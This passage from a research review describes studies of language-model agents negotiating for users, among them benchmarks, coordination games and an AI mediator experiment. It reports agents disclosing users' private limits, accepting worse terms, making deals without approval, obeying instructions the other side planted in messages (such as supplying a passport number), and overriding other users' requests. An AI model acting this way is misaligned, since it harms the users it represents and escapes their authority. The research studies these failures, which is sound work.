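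The other side is a program with fixed rules, so Liu can run the same negotiation with and without the agent disclosing its user's limit and compare the results. If the agent states the limit, the program offers exactly that and doesn't change its offer. A careful rule-based agent won 70% of the available gain on average, but none of it after Liu added one sentence stating the limit. Two language models lost about 30% of the available gain when Liu added such a sentence to their messages, counting only cases where both versions ended in a deal and the model hadn't already disclosed the limit.

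Liu then tested 17 open-weight models. To succeed, an agent had to reach the right outcome without accepting terms below the limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing anything confidential. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent. At least one breach occurred in 48% of the deals the models made, so an agent that often reaches agreement can still represent its user poorly.

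The models were better at obeying the limit than at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, they stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations and accepted terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26%. Even the most successful model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, once asked an internet company for a $165 credit and added that its client would complain if she got less than $145, which is the amount she got.

The models also made a deal or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. After a user had raised the minimum, 13% of the deals met only the old minimum. An agent whose user really changes their mind would face the same problem. When the other side planted instructions in its messages, such as one to supply a passport number, the models obeyed them in 5% to 57% of negotiations.

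Liu tried remedies on only one model. A program that checked binding actions stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it had no effect on disclosures because it didn't read the agent's messages. Protective instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

The users in this benchmark state their limits exactly, so an agent never has to work out what they want. The fixed program also exploits a disclosed limit more fully than current language models usually do, so the measured loss is a worst case. But Liu doesn't count what an agent reveals through its pattern of concessions. The tests left out the leading commercial models, which may reveal less.

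### Bargaining with private information

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical ideal across 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knows how much demand to expect negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who knows only how likely each level of demand is. The ideal is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after each offer.

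The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and, before accounting for delay, achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Each extra round made a deal less valuable, and this delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat this loss in value as a stress test, not as an estimate of what waiting costs a company.

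The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A simple program could catch these mistakes because the agents had exact formulas for their profits, but no such check exists for an agent that is still learning its user's utility function.

A stronger model didn't always get a larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models from the other two companies. These results qualify the result of Project Deal, which compared only models from one company.

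Conversation also affected the division. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The buyer may have revealed private information when it could talk. But with Google's stronger models, the same restriction helped the seller. The study doesn't measure how much disclosure affected the division.

The level of patience that the prompts assigned to each side influenced the division most, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment produced. Liang and Xu point out that a company can choose this setting freely, regardless of how patient it really is. The company may therefore gain by giving its agent a false utility function. An agent that questions its user before a negotiation can't assume that the user is only trying to convey their real preferences.

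### Which studies can tell the mistakes apart

To isolate one of the three mistakes, a study has to measure it while ruling out the others or keeping them the same.

| Study | Misreading the user | Misreading the other side | Revealing too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baarslag and Kaisers | Measured | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Project Deal | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Project Swap | Measured | Not separated | Not separated |
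| Liu | Ruled out | Not separated | Measured |
| Liang and Xu | Ruled out | Not separated | Not separated |

None of these studies separately measures the effect of misreading the other side. The best evidence is still the competition study in the section on estimating utilities, where even perfect knowledge of the opponent improved the average result only slightly. But the programs in that study always knew their own side's utility, and language models may lose more or less than those programs did from not knowing the opponent.

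### When each user has a separate agent

Agents can avoid all three mistakes and still fail because they don't carry out a plan together. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of language models share a supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent had its own projects, which needed different materials and earned different rewards. Each could send up to five messages before both bought materials at the same time. If they tried to buy more of a material in total than was available, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds.

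The researchers used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both agents' projects. They also varied how much the agents' goals conflicted, and measured this conflict by comparing the best joint reward with the sum of what each agent could earn if it had all the materials to itself. The table shows how much of the best joint reward the pairs achieved.

| Best joint reward, as a share of that sum | Without messages | With messages |
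|---|---|---|
| 50% (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 100% (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Messages helped a great deal, but pairs with no conflict still fell about 13% short of the best joint reward. Some agents stuck to an early proposal or split the materials equally when another division would have earned more. Others lost track of what they had agreed. Yao and colleagues conclude that neither poor individual reasoning nor a lack of shared information fully explains the loss. Remembering earlier rounds usually helped, but it could lead agents to repeat a bad plan. When pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents had no conflict and could still improve their allocation, they repeated it in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was wiped between rounds. The other models tested were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, and newer models may coordinate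 better.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In four environments, simulated users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the group grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

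Differences between the users' utilities can't by themselves explain this gap, because the single agent had to satisfy several users too. Giving each user an agent gives each agent a reason to favour its own user, and it also means that no agent has all the information or controls all the decisions. Comparing one agent with several doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

The remedies suggest that poor coordination was a large part of the problem. In the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than trying again did, even though reading a message doesn't remove a conflict of interest. With the shared budget, appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly both helped, but either could settle a conflict as well as prevent confusion.

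In the resource game, pairs lost 37% of the best joint reward under strong conflict and 13% without any, so roughly a third of the loss under strong conflict probably had causes other than opposed goals. The true share could be higher, because scarce materials also make an ordinary misunderstanding more likely to ruin a round. It may also be quite different for a codebase or a food order.

### A neutral model that questions both sides

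A mediator that serves both parties can use information that neither would tell the other. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the pair's own deal was final. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

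Settling the price first makes it safer for both sides to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide the deadline while they are negotiating the price, since the seller could use it to ask for more. Once they agree on a price, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. If either rejects a new proposal, they keep the deal they already have.

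Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs that received one. The model almost never changed the price. It added terms that most pairs had left out, such as the payment date and who would handle the transfer. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

Older systems for improving a finished deal had much less success. In one study, 163 pairs had reached a deal that could have been better for both, and only 21 of them improved it. These systems calculated their suggestions from preferences people had stated before bargaining, and one didn't let people revise those preferences afterwards. Yang and Nyarko note that participants in an earlier experiment said their preferences had shifted during the negotiation. Yang and Nyarko's mediator asked about preferences after the deal, when the answers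 were up to date, and people didn't have to reopen the negotiation.

A mediator also leaves the decision with the user. Yang and Nyarko cite another 2026 study, in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that kept them in control but got better results when an AI negotiated in their place.

Acceptance doesn't prove that the new deals were better. The experiment had one scenario with small stakes, and it recorded people's opinions instead of scoring the terms. The pairs without a mediator had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people got in the interview or from hearing that the proposal was good for both sides.

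People who expect a mediator may also learn to mislead it. The revised deal has to divide the extra gain, so a seller who secretly wants a quick sale could claim that selling quickly is a nuisance and ask for something in return. The experiment could not have detected this, because nobody knew what each term was worth to the people who agreed to it.
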